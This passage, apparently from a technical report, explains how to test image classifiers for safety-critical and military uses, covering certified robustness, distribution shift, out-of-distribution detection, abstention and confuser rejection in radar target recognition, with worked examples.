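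$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left[\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right]$$

where $p_A$ is the probability of the most common label and $p_B$ that of the runner-up. $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. Since $p_B$ is at most $1 - p_A$, a simpler and safe version is $R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and $p_A = 0.99$, the radius is $0.5 \times 2.33$, or about 1.16.

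The noisy copies form a cloud around the original image. In the worst case, the 1 percent with wrong labels all lie on one side, more than 2.33 standard deviations from the centre, and an attacker changes the image so that the whole cloud moves in that direction. The cloud must move 2.33 standard deviations before half the copies are wrong, so a smaller move leaves the correct label in the majority.

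Testers have to estimate $p_A$ by running the classifier. If 300 noisy copies all get the same label, the $3/n$ rule gives 95 percent confidence that $p_A$ is at least 0.99, which corresponds to a radius of 1.16. With 30,000 such copies, the radius rises only to 1.86. The proof also applies only to the majority vote over noisy copies, so a drone in use would have to run its classifier hundreds of times on each photograph. The noise also makes recognition harder, since a standard deviation of 0.5 is about 128 grey levels. Cohen's team certified correct labels for 49 percent of ImageNet test images at a radius of 0.5.

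### Proofs for fog and rotation

A radius of 1.16 is small for a photograph with 150,528 colour values. If the change is spread evenly, each value can move by $1.16/\sqrt{150{,}528}$, or about three quarters of a grey level. The radius also covers changing a single colour value from 0 to 1, which has size 1, but not turning one black pixel white, which changes three values and has size $\sqrt{3}$, about 1.73.

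The changes caused by fog and rotation are far outside the radius. If light haze brightens every value by 20 grey levels, the change has size 30, about 26 times the radius. If a slight rotation changes only 5 percent of the values, but by 100 grey levels each, the size is 34. People would easily recognise the truck in both images, but the proof does not cover either one.

A proof can cover larger changes if it covers only one kind. Testers can brighten or darken each whole copy by a random amount instead of adding separate noise to every pixel. The formula then gives a radius measured in brightness. If the random amount has a standard deviation of 20 grey levels and 99 percent of the copies get the label "truck", the label will stay the same under any uniform brightness change of up to 46 grey levels, as long as no pixel value goes past black or white. Measured in $\ell_2$, that change is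 about 60 times larger than the previous radius.

Linyi Li, Maurice Weber and colleagues developed this approach in *TSS* (2021) for transformations such as blur, brightness, contrast and rotation. Rotation is harder because each new pixel value must be computed from neighbouring ones, so rotating a picture twice does not give exactly the same result as rotating it once by the total angle. Their method checks many angles and calculates how much the image can change between them. It certified 30.4 percent of ImageNet test images against any rotation of up to 30 degrees in either direction. This was a large advance for proofs, but nearly 70 percent of the images remained uncertified.

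Proofs for brightness and contrast could cover a simple form of fog. When the drone looks straight down at flat ground, every point is about equally far from the camera, so the atmospheric scattering model reduces contrast by a single factor and adds the same brightness everywhere. A proof that covers both changes together would cover this uniform fog, but not a bank of fog over half the road. It would also hold only for fog as the model describes it, and the model failed to reproduce the colours that researchers photographed in a chamber of real fog.

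### Whether small attacks matter when nobody is attacking

Researchers disagree about whether attack tests are relevant to the safety of systems that may never be attacked, such as a car's emergency brake. Meyers (2025), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, a doctoral thesis based on papers with Tommy Löfstedt, Erik Elmroth and others, argues that they are, because dust, lens flare and faulty sensors also change pixel values and might by chance produce the kind of error an attack would find. On this view, the failure rate in use lies between the failure rate on clean images and the higher rate under attack.

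This would greatly reduce the resources needed for testing. Meyers and his co-authors tried hundreds of combinations of attacks and defences on CIFAR-10 and on handwritten digits, using only 100 images for each attack. The attacks usually took no more than a few seconds per image. No defence helped against every attack, and every model fell far short of safety standards. They later developed a measure that predicts failure under attack, so developers can reject a weak design early.

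If the attack succeeds on 40 of 100 images, that is enough to reject a model. Accepting a model takes more images, because 100 without a failure are evidence only that the failure rate is below 3 percent. The failure rate under attack is also not a reliable upper limit, since a stronger attack may find more errors and heavy fog changes an image by far more than the attack is allowed to.

The results are also difficult to compare with safety standards, because Meyers and his co-authors divide the number of errors by the computer's processing time. As they acknowledge, the same model therefore has a higher failure rate on a faster computer. In a car, however, the camera supplies the same number of images per second whichever computer processes them.

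The argument against the relevance of worst-case tests is that the changes they find may be very unlikely to occur by chance. In the example with 150,528 colour values, random noise had practically no chance of producing the effect that a chosen change produced easily. *RoMA* (2021) therefore estimates how likely a random change is to cause an error. This is closer to the standard in aviation rules, which limit the most serious failures to one in a billion hours. The method runs the model on randomly altered images, transforms the scores if necessary, and fits a normal distribution to them. It found large differences in robustness between classes.

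Such estimates depend on events too rare to observe. If an error requires a score six standard deviations above the average, its probability is about one in a billion. If the true spread is 10 percent larger than the estimate, errors are about 25 times as likely. Random pixel changes are also a poor model of dust or haze, which affect many neighbouring pixels in the same way. The person detectors that failed in barely visible haze support Meyers's concern about fragile models. However, Pezzementi and colleagues found that weakness by simulating haze, not by searching for the worst pixel changes.

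For the brake, tests with realistic haze, blur and dirt are therefore more informative than a low error rate under small attacks, especially if the training needed to reach that rate causes more errors on clear days. The drone does face an enemy, but he probably cannot change the pixel values in its camera by a few grey levels. He can paint the roof of a truck, which changes a small area of the image by far more than these budgets allow, so the drone's testers also need to photograph painted trucks.

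## Performance on unfamiliar images

The drone's classifier should still label a truck under snow but refuse to label a combine harvester, so it needs two separate tests. One measures whether accuracy holds when known classes appear in new conditions, and the other measures how well the system detects objects that belong to no known class. Improving the result on one test can worsen the result on the other. For example, a system that refused every slightly unusual image would correctly reject the harvester but would also reject most of the snowy trucks.

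### Known classes in new conditions

The mildest test of the first kind uses new images collected as closely as possible to the way the old ones were. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built such a test set for ImageNet. They took photographs from the same website and a similar period, hired workers through an online service, as the original team had, and gave them the original instructions. The most accurate classifier scored 82.9 percent on the old images and 72.2 percent on the new ones, and most others lost between 11 and 14 points. With 10,000 new images, random error is only about one point.

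Developers had been adjusting their models to the old test set for years, which might explain the loss. But then the newest models should have lost the most, and they tended to lose slightly less than older ones. A straight line describes the results well:

$$\text{new accuracy} = 1.11 \times \text{old accuracy} - 20.2\%$$

Recht and colleagues conclude that the new images are slightly harder. When they kept only the easiest candidates, accuracies returned almost exactly to their original levels. A small difference in how people selected the photographs had therefore lowered accuracy by about as much as five years of research had raised it.

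For *ObjectNet*, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) had workers photograph objects in their own homes, with the background, rotation and viewpoint chosen at random, so a chair might lie on its side in a bathroom. The resulting 50,000 images cover 313 classes, 113 of which are also in ImageNet. On those shared classes, classifiers were 40 to 45 percentage points less accurate than on ImageNet.

Another cause of that drop, according to *ObjectNet Dataset* (2020), is that the classifiers received whole cluttered scenes although each label named a single object. *Complementary datasets to COCO for object detection* (2022) reports that performance improves by 20 to 30 percent when classifiers receive only the isolated object. The drone's testers should decide whether to test the classifier on whole photographs or on vehicles that a detector has already cut out.

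For evidence from practical use, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, assembled ten data sets with changes that occur naturally. These are four of the image tasks:

| Task | What is new | Measure | Familiar conditions | New conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals in camera-trap photographs | Cameras | Macro F1 | 47.0 | 31.0 |
| Tumours in tissue slides | Hospital | Accuracy | 93.2% | 70.3% |
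| Wheat heads in fields | Continent | Accuracy | 63.3% | 49.6% |
| Land use in satellite images | Years | Accuracy in the worst region | 48.6% | 32.3% |

Macro F1 scores each species on both missed animals and false identifications, then averages the scores, so rare species count as much as common ones. In *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), the camera-trap training images came from 243 cameras and the new images from 48 others.

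A model may score lower in a new place because the images there are harder, rather than because they are unfamiliar. For example, wheat grows more densely in some regions, which makes the heads difficult to tell apart. To check for this in the wheat and satellite tasks, Koh and colleagues trained a second model partly on images from the new conditions and tested both models under those conditions. The second model did much better, so the images were not too hard to learn. The camera-trap and tumour comparisons lack this control.

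We also can't estimate from the table how often such losses occur, because Koh and colleagues chose data sets with large ones. They left out a set of driving images because moving to new locations caused no appreciable loss. In the tumour test, accuracy at the new hospital varied between repeated training runs with a standard deviation of 6.4 points, so a good result for one trained version is little evidence of how the next will perform.

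### Models pretrained on very large image collections

Many current models first learn general features from a huge collection of images, often from the web. Developers then adapt them to a particular task. *DINOv3* (2025) compares several such models by leaving their features unchanged and training only a final layer on ImageNet. The first row below shows the best model from the 2019 study, and the fourth column gives the error rate on the new ImageNet test set divided by the rate on the old one.

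| Model | Old ImageNet test | New ImageNet test | Growth in errors | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1.6 times | |
| DINOv2 | 87.3% | 79.5% | 1.6 times | 66.4% |
| SigLIP 2 | 89.1% | 81.6% | 1.7 times | 78.6% |
| PE | 89.3% | 81.6% | 1.7 times | 80.2% |
| DINOv3 | 88.4% | 81.4% | 1.6 times | 79.0% |

Classifiers have become better at handling unfamiliar images. DINOv3 loses 7 points on the new test set, where PNASNet lost nearly 11, and scores 3.5 points more than the straight line from 2019 predicts. On ObjectNet it beats its predecessor, DINOv2, by almost 13 points. But the error rate still grows by the same factor as in 2019. This factor matters more for a safety claim than the loss in points, because a limit on failures applies to the error rate.

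Specialised images remain harder to classify. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) adapts CLIP, a network trained on images and their captions. Without further training, CLIP scored only 11.0 on photographs from new camera traps. The adapted version scored 49.6 on familiar cameras and 38.1 on new ones, a gap of 11.5 points, compared with 16 in the original WILDS test. Accuracy in the worst region of the satellite task rose from 32.3 to 42.8 percent, so most answers there were still wrong.

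Larger general-purpose models have the same problem. *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (2025) reports that LLaVA-1.5, a language model that accepts images, scored 4.6 on the camera-trap task before training on such photographs and 91.1 afterwards. InstructBLIP scored only 12.1 even after training. A trained model can also lose much of the benefit in another region. The model in *WildIng* (2026), trained on photographs from the Serengeti, correctly classified 50 and 40 percent of images in two test sets from elsewhere. The drone's developers could use fewer training images by starting from a pretrained model, but they would still need test flights in new places.

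### Whether performance declines gradually

Lohn disputes the common claim that neural networks are brittle, meaning that they work well within certain limits and break down outside them. If performance declines gradually as images become less like the training set, there is no sharp point at which a model stops being safe, and testers have to measure how fast it gets worse.

Lohn altered 1,000 ImageNet photographs in ten ways, including blur, noise, darkening and blocked-out areas, each at ten strengths, and tested five networks on the results. In most cases accuracy fell gradually as the alterations grew stronger, but in some it dropped more suddenly. Many small patches reduced accuracy more than one large patch covering the same area. Lohn considers the decline broadly comparable to that of humans, but ran no human trials and cites a study in which people outperformed networks on most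 alterations.

The natural-shift results support part of this argument. The models made many more mistakes on images from a new camera or hospital, but they were not useless. However, even a very small shift can lower accuracy. It fell by more than ten percentage points on the second ImageNet test set, although its makers were trying to change nothing.

A gradual fall in accuracy can mean a steep rise in failures. If accuracy slips from 99.99 to 99.9 percent, the curve looks flat, but the model makes ten times as many errors and drops a whole safety integrity level. Average accuracy can also hide sudden failures. For example, a model might label each of 100 photographs correctly until fog reaches a certain density, and wrongly from then on. If that density varies evenly across the photographs, average accuracy falls in a straight line, even though the model fails abruptly on each one. The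 drone's officer acts on one photograph at a time, so the average gives no warning of when the model will fail on that photograph.

Testers can increase artificial blur one step at a time, but they can't introduce a natural change, such as a new hospital, gradually. They also don't know in advance how large its effect will be. They could not have predicted from the task descriptions that performance would fall by 23 points at new hospitals but hardly at all in new driving locations.

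Lohn proposes that certifiers define levels of unfamiliarity, from "near-distribution" to "very far", and set a tolerated failure rate for each. They would then estimate how often the system will meet each level. Here is a version for the drone with invented figures:

| Conditions | Share of photographs | Error rate | Errors per 10,000 photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry summer days | 90% | 0.1% | 9 |
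| Light rain | 9% | 1% | 9 |
| Snow | 1% | 20% | 20 |
| All | 100% | 0.38% | 38 |

More than half of the errors come from the 1 percent of photographs with snow. A test using only photographs from dry summer days would give a failure rate about a quarter of the true one. The scheme is sound, but it needs real photographs from every level and a reliable forecast of how often each level will occur. It can also help set a boundary for the operating conditions when the model provides none. The boundary should be the point where the measured failure rate exceeds the tolerated rate.

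### Three scores for detecting unknown objects

None of this helps with the harvester image. To reject it, the system needs to score how familiar an image is and give no label when the score falls below a threshold.

The simplest score is the maximum class probability, which is the highest softmax output. If an image of a harvester gets 0.50 for truck, 0.30 for carrier and 0.20 for tank, a threshold of 0.8 rejects it. But no threshold on this score can separate the truck image, whose logits were 4, 1 and 0, from an image with logits of −4, −7 and −8, because both score 0.936.

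The energy score takes account of the overall level of the logits, which softmax discards. Its usual form is

$$E = -\ln \sum_i e^{z_i}$$

where $z_i$ is the logit of class $i$. For the truck, the sum is $e^4 + e^1 + e^0 = 58.3$, which gives an energy of −4.07. For the other image the energy is +3.93. A low energy counts as familiar, so a threshold of zero would accept the truck and reject the other image. Energy fails when an unknown object strongly resembles a known one. A harvester with a truck-like cab and wheels may produce a high truck logit and therefore a low energy.

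The third score uses the features that the network computes just before its logits. Developers store these features for the training images, and the system measures the distance from each new image's features to the nearest stored ones. With only two features, a training truck might lie at (7, 2). A new truck at (7.3, 2.4) is 0.5 away from it, while a harvester at (4, 6) is 5 away. In practice there are hundreds of features, and developers often use the distance to, say, the tenth-nearest training image, so that one odd example cannot make a strange image look familiar. This method can detect an object that resembles no class in particular. It fails if the network never learned a feature that distinguishes harvesters from trucks, because their features are then too similar.

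### Measuring a detector on ten images

Testers judge these scores on a mixture of known and unknown objects. Here are ten invented scores, where higher means more familiar:

| Objects | Scores |
|---|---|
| Five trucks | 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.75, 0.40 |
| Five harvesters | 0.70, 0.60, 0.35, 0.30, 0.20 |

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarises performance across all possible thresholds. The curve plots the share of known objects accepted against the share of unknown objects accepted as the threshold moves. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen known object scores higher than a randomly chosen unknown one, so guessing would give 0.5. The five trucks and five harvesters form 25 pairs. The first four trucks each score higher than all five harvesters, and the last truck scores higher than three, so the AUROC is 23/25, or 0.92.

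The false-positive rate at 95 percent acceptance describes a single threshold. Testers set the threshold low enough to accept at least 95 percent of known objects, then count the unknown objects it also accepts. With five trucks, it has to accept all of them, because four would be only 80 percent. The threshold can therefore be no higher than 0.40, so it also accepts the harvesters that scored 0.70 and 0.60. The false-positive rate is 40 percent, although the AUROC looked good.

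Studies differ in whether they treat known or unknown objects as the positives, so readers have to check. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) treats unknown objects as the positives. It sets the threshold to catch 95 percent of them and reports the share of known objects rejected by mistake. In the example, catching all five harvesters means rejecting everything that scores up to 0.70. This also rejects one truck in five, so the same scores give a rate of 20 percent.

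### Near and far unfamiliar classes

Unknown images are harder to reject when they resemble the known ones. A harvester, for example, is harder to reject than a lake. *OpenOOD* (2022), the first version of a widely used benchmark, called unknown images "near" if only their classes were new and "far" if the kind of image obviously differed as well. The later version by Zhang and colleagues tests nearly 40 methods on classifiers trained on ImageNet. The known images are 45,000 images from ImageNet. The near group consists of SSB-hard, with 49,000 images from 980 other classes, and NINCO, with 5,879 hand-selected images. The far group includes nature photographs and images of textures.

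Detectors often do much worse on the near group, partly because Zhang and colleagues sorted the ImageNet groups by how difficult they were for detectors. Their other findings do not depend on this sorting. No method was best on every data set, so there is no overall best method for the drone's developers to adopt. All methods also had serious difficulty when the images of known objects included some taken in unfamiliar conditions. A score that falls for harvesters tends to fall for trucks in snow too, and a single threshold cannot then separate the two.

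Pretrained models help with some closely related classes. On one set of these, *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports a false-positive rate of 17 percent for DINOv2 with nearest-neighbour distance and 30 percent for a CLIP-based method. Results on field data are less encouraging. In *A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Vision-Language Models* (2025), CLIP-based methods stayed close to the baseline on satellite images. On camera-trap photographs, training CLIP on a few examples per species made it better at naming known species, but the versions without this training were better at detecting unknown ones. Developers who improve a classifier therefore have to test its detector again.

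### How a test can flatter a detector

The score depends largely on which unknown objects are in the test. If a detector has an AUROC of 0.98 on lakes and houses and 0.70 on farm machinery, a test with nine images of lakes and houses for every one of farm machinery gives an overall AUROC of 0.95. The drone's testers should report each group separately and give most weight to objects that resemble its targets, such as the field ambulance.

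Developers can also tune a detector to the test. Earlier studies often chose settings using the same unknown images they later used for scoring. Zhang and colleagues avoid this by keeping separate classes for tuning. Some methods also train on examples of unknown objects. In the first version of OpenOOD, classes from those examples reappeared in the test, so the detector only had to recognise kinds of objects it had been trained to reject. Conversely, a detector looks worse than it is when the "unknown" images overlap with the known classes. Researchers removed 1,203 such images from one collection.

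Pretraining on web images raises a harder problem, because those images probably include combine harvesters, perhaps with the word "harvester" in the caption. A test with harvesters then measures how well the network separates two familiar things. This is fair if the drone will encounter harvesters, but it is weak evidence of how the network will handle a vehicle that first appears after training. SSB-hard has a similar weakness, because its classes come from ImageNet-21K, a larger collection that developers use to pretrain many networks. Barbu and colleagues put a thin red border around every ObjectNet image so that others could find copies in training collections. The border can reveal a copied photograph, but not whether the training data included other photographs of the same object.

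Testers can reduce the problem by using objects that are new or rare enough to be absent from the web, but they still have to think of those objects first. The National Academies point out that designers can hardly anticipate how novelty will enter a system's surroundings, which makes it difficult to collect test data for it. Even if a detector rejects all 300 of 300 different unknown objects, the result supports a miss rate below 1 percent only for objects from the same source.

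### When refusing to answer makes a system safer

A system can also refuse when an object belongs to a known class but the classifier is likely to be wrong. Researchers call this abstention. Coverage is the share of images that the system answers, and risk is the error rate on those answers. Raising the minimum score usually lowers both, as in this invented test on 1,000 photographs:

| Minimum score | Answered | Wrong answers | Error rate on answers |
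|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 50 | 5% |
| 0.60 | 900 | 27 | 3% |
| 0.80 | 750 | 9 | 1.2% |
| 0.95 | 500 | 2 | 0.4% |

The last step rejects 250 more photographs, of which the classifier would have labelled 7 incorrectly and 243 correctly. Two high-confidence errors remain even when the classifier labels only half of the photographs.

Plotting risk against coverage for every threshold gives a curve. The area under it is smaller when the score ranks errors lower, but also when the classifier is more accurate. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (2026) therefore uses the excess area, which corrects for accuracy, to compare methods on corrupted images, artistic renditions and other unfamiliar versions of ImageNet's classes. Tests under changed conditions are necessary because the curve can change. In snow, the drone might accept 600 answers at its threshold of 0.80, 60 of them wrong, which is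 a risk of 10 percent instead of 1.2 percent. The National Academies also want developers to calibrate uncertainty to the conditions after deployment.

Even a good curve does not show what happens to the refused images. At a threshold of 0.80, the drone passes 250 photographs to the officer. If he mislabels 4 percent of these difficult cases, he adds 10 errors to the classifier's 9, for a total error rate of 1.9 percent across all photographs. If he is also unsure, he can decide not to attack, which is safe as long as waiting endangers nobody.

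An emergency brake has no such option. At ten images a second, refusing 1 percent of images means 360 refusals an hour. Braking each time would cause crashes, and not braking would mean failing to stop for some pedestrians. Lohn gives the example of a car without a steering wheel, which cannot hand control to a sleeping passenger and must either swerve or stay on course, however unfamiliar the image. The same applies to a weapon that has lost radio contact with its operators, unless its designers have made holding fire the default.

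When the camera's classifier rejects an image, the car could rely on radar or lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Lohn notes that the system then depends on fewer components. If thick fog causes the rejections and also weakens the lidar, the backup works poorly when the car needs it. Testers therefore have to measure how well the remaining sensors perform when the classifier rejects an image.

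## Confuser rejection in radar target recognition

Radar works at night, and fog hardly affects it. An aircraft with synthetic aperture radar (SAR) sends out pulses as it flies and combines the echoes from along its path into a detailed image. Armed forces use these images to search large areas for vehicles. Automatic target recognition (ATR) programs find the vehicles and identify their type.

Most vehicles in such an area are not targets. A program trained to recognise tanks will also receive images of farm trucks, buses and bulldozers, and labelling one of these as a tank could get civilians killed. Inkawhich, Davis and colleagues (2021) observe that most SAR recognisers are nevertheless designed to maximise accuracy on a limited set of classes, without regard to what happens when something else turns up.

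Confusers are especially troublesome in radar images. Bray and Erteza (2021), in *Next-Gen SAR ATR*, slides from the US weapons laboratory Sandia, explain that a vehicle usually covers only a few hundred pixels and that its appearance changes radically with its orientation. A truck facing north may look more like a tank than like the same truck facing east.

One experiment on the slides shows why confusers need a separate test. Sandia trained a network to separate nine types of vehicle from natural clutter (echoes from things like trees and rocks), and it labelled 99.91 percent of 23,528 test images correctly. The test set included 274 images of a bulldozer that was not in the training set, and the network labelled all of them "target". Sandia counted those labels as correct because the aim was to tell vehicles from clutter. If the bulldozer had counted as a confuser, the network would have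 rejected none of the confuser images, but its accuracy would still have been 98.7 percent.

### The MSTAR images

The bulldozer and the nine other vehicles come from MSTAR (Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition), a data set from a 1990s DARPA programme unrelated to the STAR tool. *The Adaptive SAR ATR problem set (AdaptSAPS)*, by Wise, Fitzgerald and Ross, describes the public part. An airborne radar recorded vehicles near Huntsville, Alabama, in September 1995 and at Eglin Air Force Base, Florida, in November 1996, with a resolution of about 30 centimetres. The 17,096 images show tanks, armoured carriers, mobile guns, a truck, a bulldozer and Slicy, a metal test object made of simple geometric shapes.

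The radar viewed the vehicles from all sides and at several depression angles, which measure how steeply it looks down. Researchers usually train on images at 17 degrees and test on images at 15 degrees, with the vehicles otherwise unchanged. These are the standard operating conditions. Extended operating conditions include larger changes:

| | Standard conditions | Extended conditions |
|---|---|---|
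| Depression angle | 17° in training, 15° in testing | 30° or 45° in testing |
| Version | Same as in training | Another version of the same type |
| Equipment | Same as in training | Fuel barrels or extra armour added |
| Moving parts | Same as in training | Turret turned or hatch open |

The standard test is easy because the two sets of images are similar. A vehicle hides the ground behind it from the radar, which leaves a dark shadow in the image. A vehicle 2 metres high casts a shadow 6.5 metres long at 17 degrees and 7.5 metres long at 15 degrees, but only 2 metres long at 45 degrees.

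The same individual vehicles also appear in both training and testing. MSTAR has eleven T-72 tanks and three BMP-2 carriers, but only one vehicle for each of the other eight types. A network that scores highly on the T-62 tank may therefore have learned to recognise only that particular T-62.

### Scores that depend on the background

A network may classify images correctly without using the vehicle at all. If every image of a tank came from one field and every image of a truck from another, the network could tell them apart by the ground. *SAR image dataset of military ground targets with multiple poses for ATR* cites earlier work in which classification remained good with the targets hidden, a sign of bias in the data. Testers can check for this by erasing the vehicles from their test images. If the network still classifies most of them correctly, its score on the complete images is not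 evidence that it recognises vehicles.

In *On the Utility and Limitations of the MSTAR Dataset for Deep Learning–Based* SAR recognition, a paper for a symposium of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), Milligan (2026) argues that MSTAR makes the task artificially easy. The images are all the same size, and each shows a single vehicle near the centre with little clutter around it. Milligan's network classified 93 percent of held-out MSTAR images correctly, but only 41 percent of images from a data set that the paper calls ATRNet-STAR, where vehicles were off centre and rotated.

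The size of this drop is doubtful. Milligan credits ATRNet-STAR to the US Air Force Research Laboratory in 2020, but China's National University of Defense Technology released the data set of that name in 2025, with 40 types of vehicle. The sample record in its user guide, *高地·慧眼 ATRNet数据集 STAR 1.0 使用说明* (2025), is for a civilian SUV, whereas Milligan lists results for ten MSTAR types. Milligan also reports testing the same network on both data sets, but the seven classes reported for it on MSTAR leave out four of those ten types, and a network with seven outputs cannot distinguish ten types.

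Milligan calls the results preliminary. The criticism of MSTAR does not depend on them, because it is based on how the images were collected. Testers can check how much centring matters by moving the vehicles in their own test images and rerunning the network.

### From correlation filters to Gaussian mixtures

The first methods for rejecting confusers used stored patterns called correlation filters, each computed from training images of one target. The program slides a filter across a new image and, at each position, multiplies it by the pixels underneath and adds up the products. A close match produces a high peak in these sums, and if no peak reaches the threshold, the program gives no label. Because the filter slides, the target can be anywhere in the image. To handle changes in orientation, designers make several filters per target, each for a range of viewing directions.

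Studies of such filters differ in how much the developers knew about the confusers. In *MINACE filter classification algorithms for ATR using MSTAR data*, Patnaik and Casasent (2005) used images of confusers and clutter to adjust their filters, then tested them on three targets and two confusers. In *SAR classification and confuser and clutter rejection tests on MSTAR ten-class data*, Patnaik and Casasent (2007) ran a harder test with ten classes and kept all confuser and clutter images out of training and validation. The 2007 design is closer to real use, where the filter has to classify or reject objects that nobody used to adjust it.

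Known confusers can still be useful. In *A demonstration of the confuser and likelihood modeling benefits for target detection*, Ross, Bryant and Zelnio (2005) compare each image with models of both targets and confusers. Suppose an image matches the tank model with a score of 0.8 and the truck model with 0.9. A program with only the tank model and a threshold of 0.7 would declare a tank, but one with both models would choose the truck. This method works only for confusers similar to the ones modeled.

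Later methods use features learned by a neural network. In reciprocal-point learning, each target has a point in the network's feature space that represents everything other than that target. Training pushes images of a tank away from the tank's point, up to a limit. The classifier gives a new image the label whose point is farthest away, but rejects the image if it is close to all the points. If the threshold is 5, the classifier labels an image "tank" when it is 9 from the tank's point and 3 from the truck's, and rejects an image when those distances are 2 and 3.

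*Calibrated confidences and prediction sets for open set SAR ATR* (Chakravarthy, Ashby and Zelnio, 2024) uses an adversarial version of this method. The system can also output a set of possible types instead of a single label, so an officer who sees "T-62 or T-72" knows that it cannot separate the two. If the user chooses an error rate of 5 percent, the set should include the true type 95 percent of the time. Such a guarantee normally holds only if the calibration images are representative of those met in use.

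A Gaussian mixture model describes where the training images lie among the features by adding several bell curves:

$$p(x) = \sum_k w_k\,\mathcal{N}(x;\mu_k,\Sigma_k)$$

Each curve has a weight $w_k$, a centre $\mu_k$ and a spread $\Sigma_k$. The program rejects an image when $p(x)$ is too low. Several curves are useful because images of one vehicle can form separate groups for front and side views. Suppose a single feature has an average of 2 in the front views and 8 in the side views, with a standard deviation of 1 in each. A confuser with a value of 5 is at the overall average, so it would look typical under a single bell curve. With a curve for each group, the density at 5 is about 45 times lower than at either centre. *The Comparability of Model Fusion to Measured Data in Confuser Rejection* (Flynn, Ebersole and Zelnio, 2025) reports that Hill used this method in 2024 on a data set called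 SAMPLE+.

### Training 25 networks to reject confusers

Flynn and colleagues used SAMPLE+ to study confuser rejection when real radar images are scarce. The original SAMPLE data set pairs real MSTAR images of ten vehicle types with synthetic ones, which a program creates by tracing how radar waves would bounce off a 3D model. For SAMPLE+, the researchers added more MSTAR vehicles. They divided the types into ten targets, three confusers for training and other confusers that the networks never saw in training.

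Their method rejects an image when its features are weak. Each network computes 128 features, and the feature magnitude $F$ is the square root of the sum of their squares. Training uses a penalty called the objectosphere loss, which makes $F$ large for targets and small for confusers:

$$\text{penalty} = \begin{cases} \max(50-F,\,0)^2 & \text{for a target} \\ F^2 & \text{for a confuser} \end{cases}$$

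At a magnitude of 30, a target adds a penalty of 400 and a confuser adds 900. A second part of the loss rewards the network for naming targets correctly and for giving all ten labels equal scores for confusers. The researchers hoped that networks trained this way would also produce weak features for confusers that were not in the training data.

They trained 25 networks from different random starting weights and averaged the magnitudes. If the average is below a threshold, the system rejects the image. Otherwise it averages the networks' outputs and chooses the label with the highest score. They trained the networks on synthetic images and up to 250 real ones, or about 19 for each of the 13 types, and tested them only on real images. Overall accuracy in the table counts rejecting a confuser as correct.

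| Networks | Real training images | AUROC | Targets named correctly, without rejection | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.823 | 43.2% | 41.2% |
| 25 | 0 | 0.797 | 35.2% | 31.6% |
| 1 | 250 | 0.912 | 86.2% | 71.0% |
| 25 | 250 | 0.952 | 92.2% | 74.0% |

Adding 250 real images helped much more than adding 24 networks. Without real images, averaging made every score worse, probably because all the networks had learned the same errors from the simulation. The researchers trained a small network to combine the 25 outputs. With 250 real images, this raised overall accuracy to 76.3 percent and left the AUROC almost unchanged.

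Even the system with an AUROC of 0.952 gave the wrong answer for about a quarter of the test images. In many of these errors, it gave a confuser one of two target labels. Flynn and colleagues identify the vehicle types only by number, so readers cannot tell whether the system mistook one tank for another or, much more worryingly, a bulldozer for a tank.

The results may also overstate performance on unseen confusers. The test set includes new images of the three confusers used in training, which should be easier to reject, and the reported scores do not separate these from the unseen types. The researchers chose the threshold that maximised the share of confusers rejected minus the share of targets rejected, but they do not describe a separate set of images for choosing it. If they used the test images, the overall accuracy is probably higher than it would be on new images. The AUROC is unaffected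 by this choice because it covers all thresholds.

### When confusers outnumber targets

An officer cannot use the AUROC or the acceptance rates alone to work out how often the label "tank" is right, because that also depends on how many confusers there are for each target. Bray and Erteza note that Sandia's older recogniser could not calculate its confidence correctly without this ratio, and the same is true of any recogniser.

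Suppose a system accepts a share $a$ of targets and a share $b$ of confusers, and that there are $r$ confusers per target. If it names every accepted target correctly, the share of its declarations that are right is

$$\frac{a}{a + rb}$$

Here are the results for a system that accepts 95 percent of targets and 5 percent of confusers:

| Confusers per target | Targets accepted, per 100 targets | Confusers accepted, per 100 targets | Declarations that are right |
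|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95 | 5 | 95% |
| 10 | 95 | 50 | 66% |
| 100 | 95 | 500 | 16% |
| 1,000 | 95 | 5,000 | 2% |

The system is the same in every row. At an army base, nearly all of its declarations might be right, while on a civilian motorway most would be false. A confidence of 95 percent that was accurate at the base would be far too high on the motorway, even if each kind of vehicle looked the same in both places.

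A stricter threshold makes a larger share of declarations correct, but the system misses more targets. If the threshold lowers the acceptance rates to 70 percent of targets and 0.1 percent of confusers, then 87.5 percent of declarations are right at 100 confusers per target, but the system misses 30 percent of the targets. At the same ratio, to be right 95 percent of the time and still accept 95 percent of targets, the system could accept only 1 confuser in 2,000. By the $3/n$ rule, showing this takes about 6,000 independent images of confusers, with none accepted. MSTAR has 573 images of its bulldozer, all of the same machine.

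AdaptSAPS, the set of test programs that Wise and colleagues built around MSTAR, specifies the proportion of each type of image. Its "Confusers" test has 40 percent targets, 30 percent confusers and 30 percent clutter. Because this test has fewer confusers than targets, a system can do well on it and still be useless on the motorway, but users can define tests with other proportions. Half of the AdaptSAPS score depends on how well the system separates targets from everything else, and half on how well calibrated its probabilities are. The system isn't told the proportions in advance, but it is given the right answer after each image, so it can adjust its probabilities.

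### What a confuser test must specify

A rejection rate means little without a list of the confusers. AdaptSAPS uses the bulldozer, a ZIL-131 truck and Slicy. Slicy is a poor substitute for a vehicle that the system might encounter on a road. Testers should also state how many individual vehicles the images show.

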